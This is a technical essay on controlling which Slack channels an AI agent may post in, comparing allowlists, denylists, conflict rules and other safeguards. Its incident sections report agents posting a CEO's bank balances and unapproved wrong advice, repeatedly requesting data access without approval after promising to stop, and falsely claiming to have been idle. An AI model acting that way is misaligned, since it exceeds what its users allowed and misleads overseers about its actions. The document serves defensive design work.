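SecureAuth suggests asking the agent to make the test posts. That checks the whole chain, but the model may make no call or may post to a channel other than #general, in which case the gateway never receives the call being tested. A short script that sends the tool calls directly is a clearer test of the gateway.

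With a script, the owner can try all 400 channel IDs with the test bot, instead of just three, and check that the policy lets through exactly two. This would also catch a single channel added by accident, which the three posts would miss unless one of them went to that channel. Kapner and colleagues' experience is a reason to test behaviour instead of only rereading the policy. Their scanner misread one kind of permission, the separate program they wrote to check it made the same mistake, and they had to withdraw 62 findings.

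The owner should repeat the tests for each tool that can post, and after any change to the list, the token, the server or the gateway. If the change closes a channel, she should also try posting to it from a session opened before the change. The table shows what each error does and how to find it.

| Error | Allowlist | Denylist | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reads the wrong argument | Refuses every post | Refuses none | Missing summaries, or a post to a forbidden channel |
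| Rule names the wrong tool, and the default permits | Permits every channel | Permits every channel | A post to a forbidden channel |
| Server adds a posting tool, and the default permits | New tool can post anywhere | New tool can post anywhere | A test of the new tool |
| Community server: posting tool enabled, channel setting missing or empty | Permits every channel | Permits every channel | A post to a forbidden channel |
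| Mistyped channel ID | Refuses the intended channel | Permits the intended channel | A test of that entry |
| Community server: no "!" on the first entry | Not applicable | Permits only the first channel | Missing answers |
| Leftover "Allow all" rule | Permits every channel | No effect if the deny rule takes precedence | A post to an unlisted channel |
| Session opened before the change | Old list still applies | Old list still applies | A post from the open session |
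| Careless edit | Permits the added channels | Permits the channels removed from the list | A test of every channel |
| Reversed line in the older server code | Permits every channel | Refuses every channel | A forbidden post that succeeds, or missing messages |

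## Using both lists: which rule wins and what the second adds

Several of the errors that make an allowlist let through channels it shouldn't have no effect on a denylist, so a company might keep a denylist as a backup, as PolicyLayer recommends. Whether the denylist blocks anything depends on how the gateway treats a channel that is on both lists.

Suppose an engineer who is tidying the deployment agent's policy adds #announcements to its allowlist by mistake. The channel is still on the denylist, so one entry permits a post there and another refuses it. Three rules for resolving such a conflict are common:

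- Deny wins: a matching refusal overrides any matching permission.
- Most specific wins: an entry that covers fewer agents or channels overrides a broader one.
- First match wins: the gateway reads the entries from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches.

| Rule | How the entries are written | Can the agent post in #announcements? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny wins | In any way | No |
| Most specific wins | The allow entry covers this agent, the deny entry all agents | Yes |
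| Most specific wins | The allow entry covers all channels, the deny entry only #announcements | No |
| Most specific wins | Both entries cover exactly this agent and this channel | Undecided without a further rule |
| First match wins | The deny entry comes first | No |
| First match wins | The allow entry comes first | Yes |

Only the "deny wins" rule gives the same answer however the entries are written. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, describe "first match" as the usual method in firewalls. Under that rule, the result depends on the order of the lines, so an engineer can let an agent post in a channel by moving a line. They also mention a rule under which the newest entry wins. That would be a poor safeguard, because a mistaken permission is normally newer than the refusal it contradicts.

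### Deny wins in AWS and Cedar

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, applies the "deny wins" rule in IAM, the system that controls who may do what in its customers' accounts. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls a refusal implicit when no rule permits the request and explicit when a rule refuses it. An allowlist that leaves out #announcements refuses posts there implicitly, so the refusal lasts only until somebody adds a permission, whereas a denylist entry keeps them blocked even after that.

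An AWS example has the same structure as the engineer's mistake. One statement allows all IAM actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List", and a second denies any whose name ends in "Report". If somebody later adds a policy that grants access to reports, AWS still refuses requests for them.

Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for writing access rules, works the same way. According to Cedar's documentation, the program that makes the decision first looks for a matching "forbid" rule and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a matching "permit" rule and refuses by default if there is none. People can therefore understand a forbid rule without reading any permit rules, including those written later. The order of the rules doesn't matter. AWS reports in *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* that its engineers proved these properties by automated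 reasoning.

AWS also offers Cedar for AI agents, in a gateway that checks their tool calls. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes an example rule that lets only one user process refunds, and only for less than $500. The rule checks the amount in the tool call, and a rule about channels could check the channel the same way.

Letting deny rules win protects a channel only while those rules work. If Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for example because the rule reads a field that isn't in the request, it skips that rule and decides using the others. Its designers considered refusing the request instead, but worried that adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones would make it refuse everything. Skipping a faulty forbid rule can open a channel, as a missing argument can in PolicyLayer's gateway, while skipping a faulty permit rule can only close one. Cedar reports these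 errors with its decision, so a gateway could be set to refuse any post for which a forbid rule failed.

A company can't tell which rule wins from the policy language alone. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service with Cedar conditions in which a forbid rule wins "under the configured evaluation priority", which suggests that administrators can change the priority. A company should therefore put a harmless channel on both lists and test whether its own gateway lets the agent post there.

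### Discord, where an allow can override a deny

Discord is a chat service with channels much like Slack's. Its administrators can deny or allow an action in a channel to everyone, to a role (a named group of members) or to one member. According to Discord's *Permissions*, the service applies a channel's settings in this order:

1. Denials for everyone
2. Permissions for everyone
3. Denials for roles
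4. Permissions for roles
5. Denials for individual members
6. Permissions for individual members

A later step can override an earlier one, so individual settings override role settings, as they would under a "most specific wins" rule. Between two roles, however, a permission overrides a denial. In Discord's example, a user has one role that may not view #coolstuff and another that may. The user can view the channel, whichever role ranks higher.

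If the company used Discord, it might block a "bots" role, which includes the deployment agent, from posting in #announcements. If somebody later gives the agent a second role, "release tools", that is allowed to post there, the agent can post despite the unchanged block on the first role. To prevent this, an administrator would have to block that bot individually. Even an individual block fails if the bot has Discord's administrator permission, which bypasses all channel settings.

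Discord's order is convenient for communities, where moderators often close a channel to most people and open it to a few. But with this order, a denial for one role can't protect against a mistaken permission for another.

### How the conflict rule affects people who write policies

Reeder and colleagues tested whether people write more accurate policies for files in Microsoft Windows under one conflict rule than another. A rule about a person can conflict with a rule about a group the person belongs to. In Windows, deny wins when two rules differ only in the people they cover, and the more specific rule wins when they differ in the files or folders they cover. The researchers proposed a method in which the more specific rule wins wherever possible and deny wins otherwise.

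The researchers recruited 54 students of technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant in charge of a music department's file server, with roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Eighteen participants used a new grid display with the researchers' method for resolving conflicts between rules. Another 18 used the same grid with the Windows method, and the last 18 used the ordinary Windows display and method. The researchers told participants that rules can combine in unexpected ways, but not how the software resolves conflicts.

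Six of the 12 tasks involved such a conflict. The researchers chose two that their own method solves without further work, two that the Windows method solves, and two that neither solves. The table shows the share of participants who completed each task without making unnecessary changes.

| Task | Grid, specific wins | Grid, Windows method | Windows display and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles joins a group that can't read certain files, but must keep his own access | 56% | 6% | 0% |
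| Kent joins a group that can't read certain files, and must lose his own access | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance must have no access to a folder, though his group can read a file in it | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria must have access to a file through her group, though she can't read its folder | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana must gain access to a file that one of her groups can't use | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo must gain access in a similar situation | 72% | 22% | 39% |
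| All six tasks | 70.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

The first two columns differ only in the conflict rule, and the last two differ only in the display. The gap between the first two is much larger. *More than skin deep* (2011), the conference paper on this experiment, reports significant differences in five of the six tasks and differences in accuracy of up to 78%, which is the gap of 78 percentage points in Jana's task.

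Many participants added a rule to give Jana access. Under the Windows method this did nothing, because the denial for her group overrode it. They had to remove her from the group or change the group's rule, and either change could affect something else. When participants clicked Jana's red squares in the grid to permit access, the squares turned green under the researchers' method but stayed red under the Windows method.

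An owner may want the deployment agent to post in #announcements during a product launch. If she adds the channel to the allowlist but forgets to remove it from the denylist, the agent still can't post. If the denylist covers all the company's agents, removing the channel may let others post there too. Cedar avoids this by allowing a forbid rule to include an "unless" clause that exempts one agent. The clause only lifts the refusal, so the agent still needs a permit rule.

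Kent's task is closer to the purpose of a safeguard. An old permission should have stopped working when a broader denial began to apply, but under "most specific wins" it didn't. The overall scores weight this failure and Jana's equally, but a company might care much more about an agent that can post in #exec than about one that can't post in #announcements during a launch. If the two situations are equally common, then based on the failure rates in these two tasks, "deny wins" is the better rule when a Kent-type failure is more than about twice as bad as a Jana-type one (78 points divided by 38).

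That ratio is rough, since the participants were students working for a few minutes with unfamiliar rules, and the researchers had no data on how often each situation arises. A channel policy with two short lists is also easier to read than a file server's permissions. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people who aren't told the conflict rule often guess wrong and will struggle to make exceptions when deny wins. That difficulty is acceptable for a denylist that exists to catch mistakes, but it would be a serious drawback for a list that teams had to edit every week.

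### A policy with an allow rule, a deny rule and hidden tools

PolicyLayer's published policy has all three parts. Adapted to the deployment agent, with a stricter default, it would have these settings:

| Part of the policy | Setting for the deployment agent |
|---|---|
| Default for tools without an entry | Refuse |
| Hidden tools | Those that delete messages, remove users, or archive or delete channels |
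| `require` rule on the posting tool | The channel must be #deploys or #agent-output |
| `deny_if` rule on the posting tool | The channel is #general, #announcements or #exec |

The gateway checks the allowlist before the denylist, and a post must pass both.

| Tool call | Allowlist | Denylist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post in #deploys | Permits | No match | Gateway forwards the post |
| Post in #payments-migration | Refuses | Not needed | Gateway blocks the post |
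| Post in #announcements | Refuses | Not needed | Gateway blocks the post |
| Post in #announcements after someone adds it to the allowlist | Permits | Refuses | Gateway blocks the post |
| Post in #payments-migration after someone adds it to the allowlist | Permits | No match | Gateway forwards the post |

The denylist changes the result only in the fourth row. In the fifth, the allowlist contains an equally mistaken entry, but that channel isn't on the denylist.

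Hiding tools adds little to this policy, because the gateway would refuse calls to them by default. It mainly prevents wasted calls. PolicyLayer's own version permits unlisted tools, so the agent could delete messages if the tool for doing so weren't hidden.

PolicyLayer's version also has a rule for `update_message`, but it contains only an allowlist. If an engineer added #announcements to both tools' allowlists, the denylist would block new posts in the channel but not edits to existing ones. A company that wants the second check has to repeat it for every tool that can change what people see.

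Because the allowlist is checked first, a `deny_if` refusal should appear in the log only if the allowlist let the call through. Even one such refusal deserves an alert, because it indicates that someone has widened the allowlist or that the allowlist has stopped working. An allowlist refusal, by contrast, may just mean that the model chose a wrong channel.

A script can compare the lists whenever someone saves the policy and reject any version that puts a channel on both. This would catch the conflict over #announcements before the agent could post there. Reeder and colleagues mention an access-control framework with a similar option that treats conflicts as errors. The script would have to expand patterns and values such as "permit all" into the channels they cover, or it would miss the mistakes that affect the most channels.

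### When the denylist makes a difference

Under deny wins, the agent can post in the channels on the allowlist that aren't on the denylist, or A − D in the earlier notation. If the allowlist is correct and shares no channel with the denylist, A − D is the same as A, and the denylist adds nothing. The argument for keeping it anyway has five premises:

1. Someone may widen the allowlist by mistake.
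2. The mistake may open a channel that is on the denylist.
3. The denylist will still work when this happens.
4. A refusal will override the mistaken permission.
5. The harm this prevents is worth the cost of keeping a second list.

The first premise is hard to dispute, given the errors people make in access policies, but some systems for agents don't account for it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework that lets an agent use part of a calendar, a web page or another resource only if an explicit permission covers it. Sharma and Grossman assume that whoever grants the permissions gets them right, and acknowledge that the framework can't prevent misuse if a trusted author omits or misconfigures a restriction. A company that doesn't want to make that assumption can add a denylist.

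The second premise limits the denylist's value more than its advocates tend to admit. If a leftover "Allow all" rule or a value such as "true" opens the whole workspace to an agent whose token reaches every channel, the agent can post in 398 channels where it shouldn't. The denylist blocks it from 3 of them and leaves 395 open. Those three may account for much of the possible harm, since every employee reads #general, but the denylist doesn't cover the channel shared with Acme.

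If the mistake adds just one channel, picked at random, that channel would be one of the three on the denylist less than 1% of the time. Mistakes aren't random, though, and an engineer looking for a channel to test with may well think of #general first. She could also add a channel that sounds suitable but has the wrong readers, such as #deploys-acme, and the denylist wouldn't catch that.

A second allowlist would cover these cases. If the gateway and the MCP server each have their own allowlist, the agent can post only in channels on both. When someone opens the gateway's list to all 400 channels, the server's list still limits the agent to 2, whereas a denylist of three channels would leave it 397. Two allowlists also mean that every legitimate new channel needs two edits, though this hardly matters for an agent with two channels. A denylist is better when a company has many agents, because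 each agent needs its own allowlist but all of them can share one denylist.

### Estimating the benefit

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an error makes the allowlist permit a denied channel, and a 10% chance that the denylist isn't working at that moment. If the two failures are independent, the chance that the agent can post in a denied channel is 5% × 10% = 0.5% a year. The denylist would reduce the expected frequency from once in 20 years to once in 200.

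But one error can disable both lists, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Let w be the yearly chance of the allowlist error, c the share of those errors that also disable the denylist, and f the chance that the denylist has failed for an unrelated reason. The yearly chance that the agent can post in a denied channel is

w × (c + (1 − c) × f)

If c is 30%, this is 5% × (30% + 70% × 10%) = 1.85%, or about once in 54 years. The denylist still prevents 63% of the cases, but the remaining risk is almost four times the first estimate.

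By the same formula, a perfect denylist, with f at zero, would reduce the risk from 1.85% to 1.5%. Halving the share of errors that disable both lists would help more, reducing the risk to about 1.2% even if the denylist stayed as unreliable as before. All these figures are invented, and they give the chance that a denied channel is open, not that the agent posts in it. The comparison doesn't depend on the 5%, but perfecting the denylist would help more if it currently failed much more often than one time in ten.

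A denylist behind an allowlist may well fail that often, because it can be broken for years without anyone noticing. If it has a 5% chance of breaking each year and nobody tests it, there is a 23% chance that it is broken after five years. A test post to #general doesn't show whether the denylist works, because the allowlist refuses the post either way. To test the denylist, the owner has to run a copy of the policy without the allow rule, using a test bot that can't reach any real channels, and check that the gateway refuses all three.

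### Errors that disable both lists

Keeping both lists is defence in depth, which means using several controls so that one control's failure doesn't by itself cause harm. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) write that this principle calls for "multiple, varied, and redundant" measures. An allowlist and a denylist in the same file are redundant but hardly varied.

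Zhang and colleagues' own design for agents uses more varied controls. One component learns which personal data to give an agent for each task, and another applies fixed rules to everything that passes between the agent and outside services. The fixed rules should hold even if the first component is misconfigured. The design is a concept tested against attacks on private data, so it can't be used to estimate how often two channel lists would fail together, but the same reasoning applies to them.

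| What the lists share | How one error can open a denied channel | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| File | Someone restores an old copy that has neither list, and the default permits | A separate file for the denylist |
| Editor | An engineer who misunderstands what #announcements is for moves it from the denylist to the allowlist | A different owner for the denylist |
| Tool name | A server update renames the posting tool, and the default permits | Default deny for unlisted tools |
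| Gateway | The agent obtains the Slack token and calls Slack directly | A restriction in Slack itself |
| Argument name | An update renames the channel argument, and someone removes the allow rule to restore the summaries | A denylist written as a requirement |

The last error happens in two steps. First, a server update renames the tool's `channel` argument to `channel_id`, and the allow rule refuses every post. Then engineers complain that their summaries have stopped, and someone traces the fault to the allow rule and deletes it, intending to write a new one later. Until then, the denylist should still block posts to the channels it names, but it also reads the old argument, so every post goes through.

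Separate ownership reduces several of these errors. In AWS, a company can set rules for its whole organisation as well as for individual accounts. AWS checks all the policies that apply to a request and refuses it if any of them contains an explicit deny (AWS, 2025). If a central team controls the organisation's rules, people who manage an account can widen their own permissions without allowing anything the central team has denied.

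The company could divide its channel lists in the same way. The deployment agent's owner would edit its allowlist, and the security team would keep one denylist for every agent. An engineer who wrongly believed that the agent belonged in #announcements would then have to persuade the security team to grant an exception before the agent could post there. This works only if the security team reviews each request before approving it.

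The shared denylist becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows. If the company has 40 agents, each with a 5% yearly chance of an error that opens a denied channel, it should expect two such errors a year. Suppose separate ownership reduces the share of these errors that also disable the denylist to 5%, and the denylist fails to block one in ten of the rest. The agents would then get access to a denied channel about once every three and a half years (0.29 times a year). But a fault in the shared denylist affects all 40 agents at once, so the company should test it more often than a list for one agent.

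Enforcing the two lists in separate programs helps protect against a fault in one of them. The community Slack server's channel setting accepts an allowlist or a denylist, but not both, so a company can put the denylist there and the allowlist in a gateway. If the gateway's policy has a fault, the server's denylist still works. Neither list helps if the agent can reach Slack without going through the server or the gateway.

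### False confidence, upkeep and unclear refusals

A second list can make people careless with the first. A reviewer who sees #general, #announcements and #exec on the denylist may approve a broad allow pattern because the dangerous channels seem to be blocked. If this doubles the yearly chance of a mistaken allowlist entry, the earlier figures give a 3.7% chance that the agent can post in a denied channel, which is still lower than the 5% without a denylist. But the risk doubles for every channel that isn't on the denylist, and nothing offsets it. A company could end up worse off overall, which seems to me the most serious objection to keeping both lists.

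One remedy is to review each allowlist change as if the denylist didn't exist. The company can also label the denylist as a backstop for three channels, so that nobody mistakes it for a complete list of sensitive channels.

Maintaining both lists takes little work. Three entries that use channel IDs rarely need editing, and a new sensitive channel stays closed to the agent even if nobody adds it to the denylist, because it isn't on the allowlist. An outdated denylist is less useful, but it doesn't give the agent access to any new channels. The exception is an entry that stops matching without warning, as when #exec gets a new ID because someone shares it with a law firm. Deliberate exceptions take more work, since the owner has to change both lists and later restore them.

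Unclear refusals can cause new errors. Suppose the owner has added #announcements to the allowlist for the launch, but a deny rule still blocks it, and the agent reports only that the gateway refused its post. She checks the allowlist, finds the right ID and can't tell what is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that administrators in this position often change settings until the refusal goes away, so she might delete the whole deny rule. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to disable security measures that are too burdensome.

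Clearer refusal messages solve much of this. PolicyLayer's sample gives the two rules different messages, one about bot output channels and one about broadcast channels, so the owner can tell which list refused the post. Cedar returns the forbid rules that caused a refusal, or none if it refused by default. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an access-control system for agents that shows administrators which rules matched a tool call and the resulting decision. The paper doesn't report whether this leads to fewer mistaken changes, but that information would at least have directed the owner to the denylist.

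### When a single allowlist is enough

One allowlist is enough if it is short, few people can edit it, and somebody checks after every change that the agent can't post to a forbidden channel. The gateway should also refuse unlisted tools by default and have no broader rule that could permit such posts. Under these conditions, a mistaken entry is unlikely, and the next test or review would probably find it.

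If the deployment agent uses a bot token without chat:write.public and belongs only to #deploys and #agent-output, its memberships are already a second allowlist, which Slack enforces separately from the gateway. If someone added #announcements to the gateway's allowlist by mistake, the bot still couldn't post there unless someone also invited it. A denylist would add little, and its owner could better spend the time checking the bot's memberships.

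The case for a denylist is stronger if the agent posts with an engineer's user token, because she may belong to #general and #announcements for good reasons, and Slack will let the agent post there too. The case is even stronger for the help agent if teams can invite it to any channel. Someone will eventually invite it to #general, and a three-entry denylist at the gateway will keep it from posting there.

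## Other controls in an enterprise deployment, and what no channel list can decide

Even when the allowlist and denylist both work, an agent can post the wrong text in a permitted channel. In two incidents from 2026, an agent posted something its user hadn't approved, and none of the reports mentions an attacker. These incidents are a fair test of what a channel list could have prevented.

### Bank balances in a company Slack channel

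Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, used two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, he gave one, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts, while the other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his work Slack. An employee then sent him a screenshot of a message in the company's Slack that contained his account balances, the costs of a house project and his regular bills. The message had appeared under Mac's own name, according to his post quoted in Tangermann's *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (2026).

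The published explanations differ. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did, which decided that a report from a "CFO" belonged in the executives' channel. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and quotes Mac as saying that it handled "an ambiguous instruction badly".

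These accounts mostly explain different steps. The shared computer, or some other link between the agents, would explain how the bank data reached an agent that could post in Slack. The similar names and the "CFO" label would explain why it chose that channel. Mac also said that nobody had prompted the agents to do this, which seems to conflict with his remark about an ambiguous instruction. Both could be true if the instruction was his standing request for a monthly summary and didn't make clear where the summary should go, but this is a guess because the reports don't give the instruction's wording.

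The accounts also differ on the audience. t3n's *Kontostand und Ausgaben gepostet* (2026) describes a public Slack channel, while Mac called it the "company exec channel" in his complaint to the agent. For a channel list, the most important unknown is whether Mac wanted his Chief of Staff agent to post in that channel at all.

If he didn't, an allowlist on that agent's Slack connection would have blocked the message, and so would a denylist that included the channel. But an agent called "Chief of Staff" could easily have had the job of sending notes to the executives. In that case the channel would have been on the allowlist and not on the denylist, so neither list would have stopped the message. A list for the finance agent would have made no difference in either case, because that agent couldn't post in Slack.

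Channel IDs might not have helped. If a model confuses two chats with similar names, it can send the gateway a valid ID for the wrong one, and the gateway will accept it if both are on the allowlist. Mint describes a similar confusion in another product, where an agent organising a birthday party treated two invited children with the same first name as one child.

### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

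In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) adds that the answer was reportedly inaccurate and that an employee followed it. Sensitive company and user data then became accessible to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled".

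If Meta had wanted the agent only to analyse questions, the allowlist could have been empty, which would have stopped the post. If Meta wanted agents to answer questions on the forum, the allowlist would have included the forum and permitted the post. A denylist would probably have permitted the post in either case, because a forum for technical questions isn't an obvious place to exclude.

Nothing in the reports suggests that the post itself contained the sensitive data. The exposure came later, when somebody acted on the advice. If a list had blocked the post, the engineer could still have read the answer and passed it on. He might have noticed the mistake first, but the reports give no way to tell. A channel rule doesn't limit what an employee can do after reading a message. To prevent the employee's action, Meta would have needed to check it first, for example by having a second person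 review any change that affects who can see user data.

### One answer for every message

An allowlist, a denylist or any combination of the two either permits or blocks each channel as a whole. If some of an agent's messages are suitable for a channel and others aren't, the list can't block the unsuitable ones without also blocking the suitable ones.

For the deployment agent, m₁ could be "Payments service 4.12 is live. No rollbacks." and m₂ could be the same text followed by a database password that the model copied from the deployment record. Both would go to #deploys, which is on the allowlist.

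The problem is smaller in a channel with a narrow purpose. Almost everything the deployment agent writes suits #deploys, but an executives' channel may receive budgets, travel plans and news of a resignation, so the list is a much weaker guide to whether a particular message belongs there. A company can therefore make an allowlist more useful by giving an agent its own channel, such as #agent-output. To tell m₁ from m₂, the company still needs a control that considers more than the destination.

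### Channels where only chosen people may post

The simplest additional control is to restrict who may post in a channel using the messaging tool's own settings. If only four people in the communications team can post in #announcements, Slack should reject a message from the deployment bot even if the gateway has failed. The restriction also covers agents the company connects later, without anyone updating a list for each one.

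This works for channels with many readers and few writers. It doesn't suit #exec, where every member needs to talk, or #deploys, where engineers discuss the summaries. In #announcements, it causes some delay when a person outside the chosen group has news to share.

A restriction on who may post offers little protection when an agent posts as a person. The message at XMTP Labs appeared as Mac's own, and any list of people allowed to post in an executives' channel would include the chief executive. The restriction is much more useful for agents with a bot token, but it can't prevent a permitted bot from posting the wrong text.

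Slack also has a permission that gives an agent additional powers in one kind of channel. In a code channel, only the assigned bot can publish extra material such as a tab showing code changes. Slack doesn't let agents add these tabs to ordinary channels, but agents don't need this permission to post ordinary messages.

### Human approval

With an approval rule, the gateway holds a tool call until a person accepts or rejects it. The person can see both the text and the destination, so they can distinguish m₁ from m₂. A reviewer who saw Mac's bank balances above the words "Exec Team" would very probably have rejected that message.

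The security company NewCore has described such a gateway, which its own staff use. According to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data even after being told*, two Grok Bot agents made 31 requests over five days for access to email, Slack, calendars and other services without their owners' approval. One employee rejected the agent's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon. The agent replied that it would stop offering them, but tried again the next morning. The gateway required a person to approve each request and refused any that nobody approved within three minutes, so all 31 failed.

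The requests came from a feature that lets the agent check connected services in the background. This makes it more believable that nobody had prompted Mac's agents, as he said, though it doesn't prove the same feature caused his leak. NewCore sells gateways, so it has an interest in the result. The 31 requests were attempts to reach data rather than to post messages, but a gateway can hold a post in the same way.

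The three-minute limit denies any request that no one answers in time. That was right for requests made while the owners were asleep, but it would be less convenient for the deployment agent. If an engineer responds in time to 80% of requests, 6 of the 30 daily summaries would never appear. The company could allow an hour instead, but a summary that arrives an hour late is less useful to people watching a deployment.

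At 20 seconds each, 30 approvals take ten minutes a day, but the demand on the engineer's attention is a bigger problem. The engineer reads about 210 summaries a week to catch perhaps two misplaced ones, and will probably start approving summaries without reading them. The allowlist already catches these errors without human review, so it makes more sense to ask for approval only in unusual cases, such as when a summary mentions a customer by name.

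Approval also has to cover every way an agent can reach the same result. Mint describes a woman whose shopping agent normally sent her a link to approve credit card purchases. It bought a bikini with store credit, which didn't require the link, and she says she never approved the order. In Slack, approval would have to cover scheduled messages too. A simple alternative is to permit only Slack's tool for drafting messages, so that a person has to send each one. But if the agent writes 30 routine summaries a day, having a person send each one removes most of the reason for using an agent.

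The gateway should ask a named person for approval directly, through a page or message that the agent can't write to. Slack doesn't control who may instruct an agent in a code channel, and the agent receives every member's messages. If the agent treats a "yes" in the channel as approval, a contractor there could give it.

Approval would have been less reliable at Meta, because bad technical advice can be harder to recognise than a bank balance in the wrong place. The engineer would have had a chance to stop the answer, but he had asked the agent to analyse a question he may not have been able to answer himself.

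### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of calls an agent can make in a given time. It helps against loops, such as when an agent fails to detect Slack's confirmation, treats the post as failed and sends it again.

Slack already rate-limits each tool or type of action. The same limits apply to calls through its MCP server and direct API calls, so an agent can't escape them by going around the gateway. But they are far too high to keep an agent's posts to a sensible number. According to Slack, an agent can schedule at least 50 messages a minute, or 3,000 an hour, which is as many as the deployment agent should post in 100 days. An agent can also create at least 20 conversations a minute, enough to double the number of channels in a 400-channel workspace in 20 minutes.

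A company can set a lower rate limit in its own gateway. A limit of ten posts an hour would stop the deployment agent's loop after ten messages, which would annoy the 40 engineers in #deploys but do little other harm. But if a security fix requires 25 deployments in an hour, the gateway would block 15 summaries when engineers most want them. It could instead combine the later summaries into one message, or alert the owner, who can raise the limit for the day.

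No practical rate limit would have prevented either incident, since one post was enough to cause each. A rate limit should count posts from all of the agent's tools together. If each tool has its own limit, an agent that reaches the limit for sending messages can continue by scheduling them.

### Content scanning

A data loss prevention (DLP) scanner reads the text of a message and blocks it or raises an alert if it finds forbidden content. It usually searches for patterns, such as the format of a payment card number or the prefix that a cloud provider puts on its access keys. Slack says its own DLP also covers messages in code channels. The diffs and previews that agents publish there are files, so a company should test separately whether its scanner reads them.

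Patterns work well for secrets with a fixed form. A database password in a deployment summary may have no such form, but a scanner could still catch it if the record labels it "password". Mac's message would have been harder to detect because, according to Tangermann, it listed amounts of money next to ordinary words, including septic tank drains and "card paydowns". Amounts of money are common in messages between executives, so a rule that blocked them would have made the channel nearly useless to the agent. The answer on Meta's forum was a problem because it was wrong, and it may have contained nothing forbidden.

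False alarms are the main drawback of a broader scanner. The deployment agent posts about 10,950 summaries a year. If 10 of them contain something the readers shouldn't see, a scanner that catches 80% of those and blocks 1% of the harmless ones would stop 8 bad summaries and miss 2. It would also block about 109 harmless ones, roughly 14 for each bad one it stops. These figures are invented, but whenever bad messages are this rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms.

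A language model used as the scanner could take the audience into account. It might flag a household budget as out of place in a work channel, which no list of patterns would. But it has the same weakness as a rule in the prompt, so a company shouldn't rely on it to enforce a strict rule.

For an agent with one repetitive task, a template is better than a scanner. The gateway could accept only messages of the form "[service] [version] is live. [number] rollbacks." and check each field against the deployment system's records. This would keep passwords and customers' names out of the messages. The company would lose the explanations a language model can add, such as a sentence on what changed in the new version. It could still let the agent post longer summaries in #agent-output, if that channel has fewer readers.

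### Audit logs

Logs can help people deal with a message sooner and work out afterwards what happened, but they don't stop it from being posted. At XMTP Labs, a person noticed the message before any software did, and other executives could read it for about two hours, according to Heute. A log would have sped up the response only if it had triggered an alert, which requires a rule for recognising unusual posts.

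The record of tool calls could settle much of what is unclear about that incident, since it would show which agent called Slack, with whose token, and what text the finance agent had passed on beforehand. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute. When a NewCore employee asked the agent about its activity, it answered that it had been idle overnight. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that the requests didn't appear in Grok Bot's own logs. NewCore found them in its gateway's logs. The log should therefore come from a program that the agent can't change and its vendor doesn't control.

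If an agent posts with a user token, the log also has to separate the agent's actions from the person's. Slack provides audit logs for activity through its MCP server. It requires each program that connects to the server to have a registered app with a fixed ID, partly so that it can link requests to that app in its logs. In code channels, Slack logs when a channel is created or archived and when its membership changes, but it doesn't separately log each thing the agent does there, so an investigator would have to read the channel itself to reconstruct the agent's actions.

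Logging the text of every message would be most useful for an investigation, but it creates a second copy of whatever leaked. After an incident like Mac's, deleting the Slack message would leave his bank balances in the log. One compromise is to record the channel, tool, app and number of readers for every call, and to keep the text for a week where only two or three people can open it.

### Rules that compare a message's sources with its readers

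An information-flow rule comes closest to the question that a channel list leaves open. It labels each source of data with the people who may read it, and permits a post only if everyone in the channel may read everything that went into the message. If R(s) is the set of people allowed to read source s, and M(c) the set of members of channel c, then a message based on sources s₁ to sₙ may go to c only if

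M(c) ⊆ R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ)

At XMTP Labs, only Mac would have been allowed to read the bank records, but the channel had several members. The rule would have blocked the post even if the channel was on the allowlist, regardless of how ambiguous the instruction was or what the finance agent was called.

For the deployment agent, suppose all 150 engineers may read deployment records, but only the 30 people in the payments team may read a ticket about a customer's outage. The 40 members of #deploys are all engineers, so a summary based on the record alone can go there. If the agent also uses the ticket, only those 30 people may read the result, and the gateway refuses the post because at least 10 members of #deploys aren't among them. Under the same rule, the gateway refuses every summary once the six people from Acme join #deploys, because none of them may read deployment records.

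Slack's MCP server has a tool that lists the members of a channel, and the limit of at least 100 calls a minute is ample for 30 summaries a day. The labels are harder, because somebody has to decide who may read each source and keep those decisions up to date, which is much more work than listing two channels. The rule also checks the members only when a summary is posted, so it can't stop people who join later from reading old summaries.

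A label protects data only while it stays attached. If the finance agent saved its report as an ordinary file on a shared computer, the Slack agent that read the file would have had text with no record of its source. Mac thought he had kept his personal and work agents separate, but separate permissions don't help when one agent can pass data to the other. Slack can't keep track of the data for its customers either. According to Slack, whatever people post in a code channel goes to the agent's provider, and Slack's commitments don't cover it after that.

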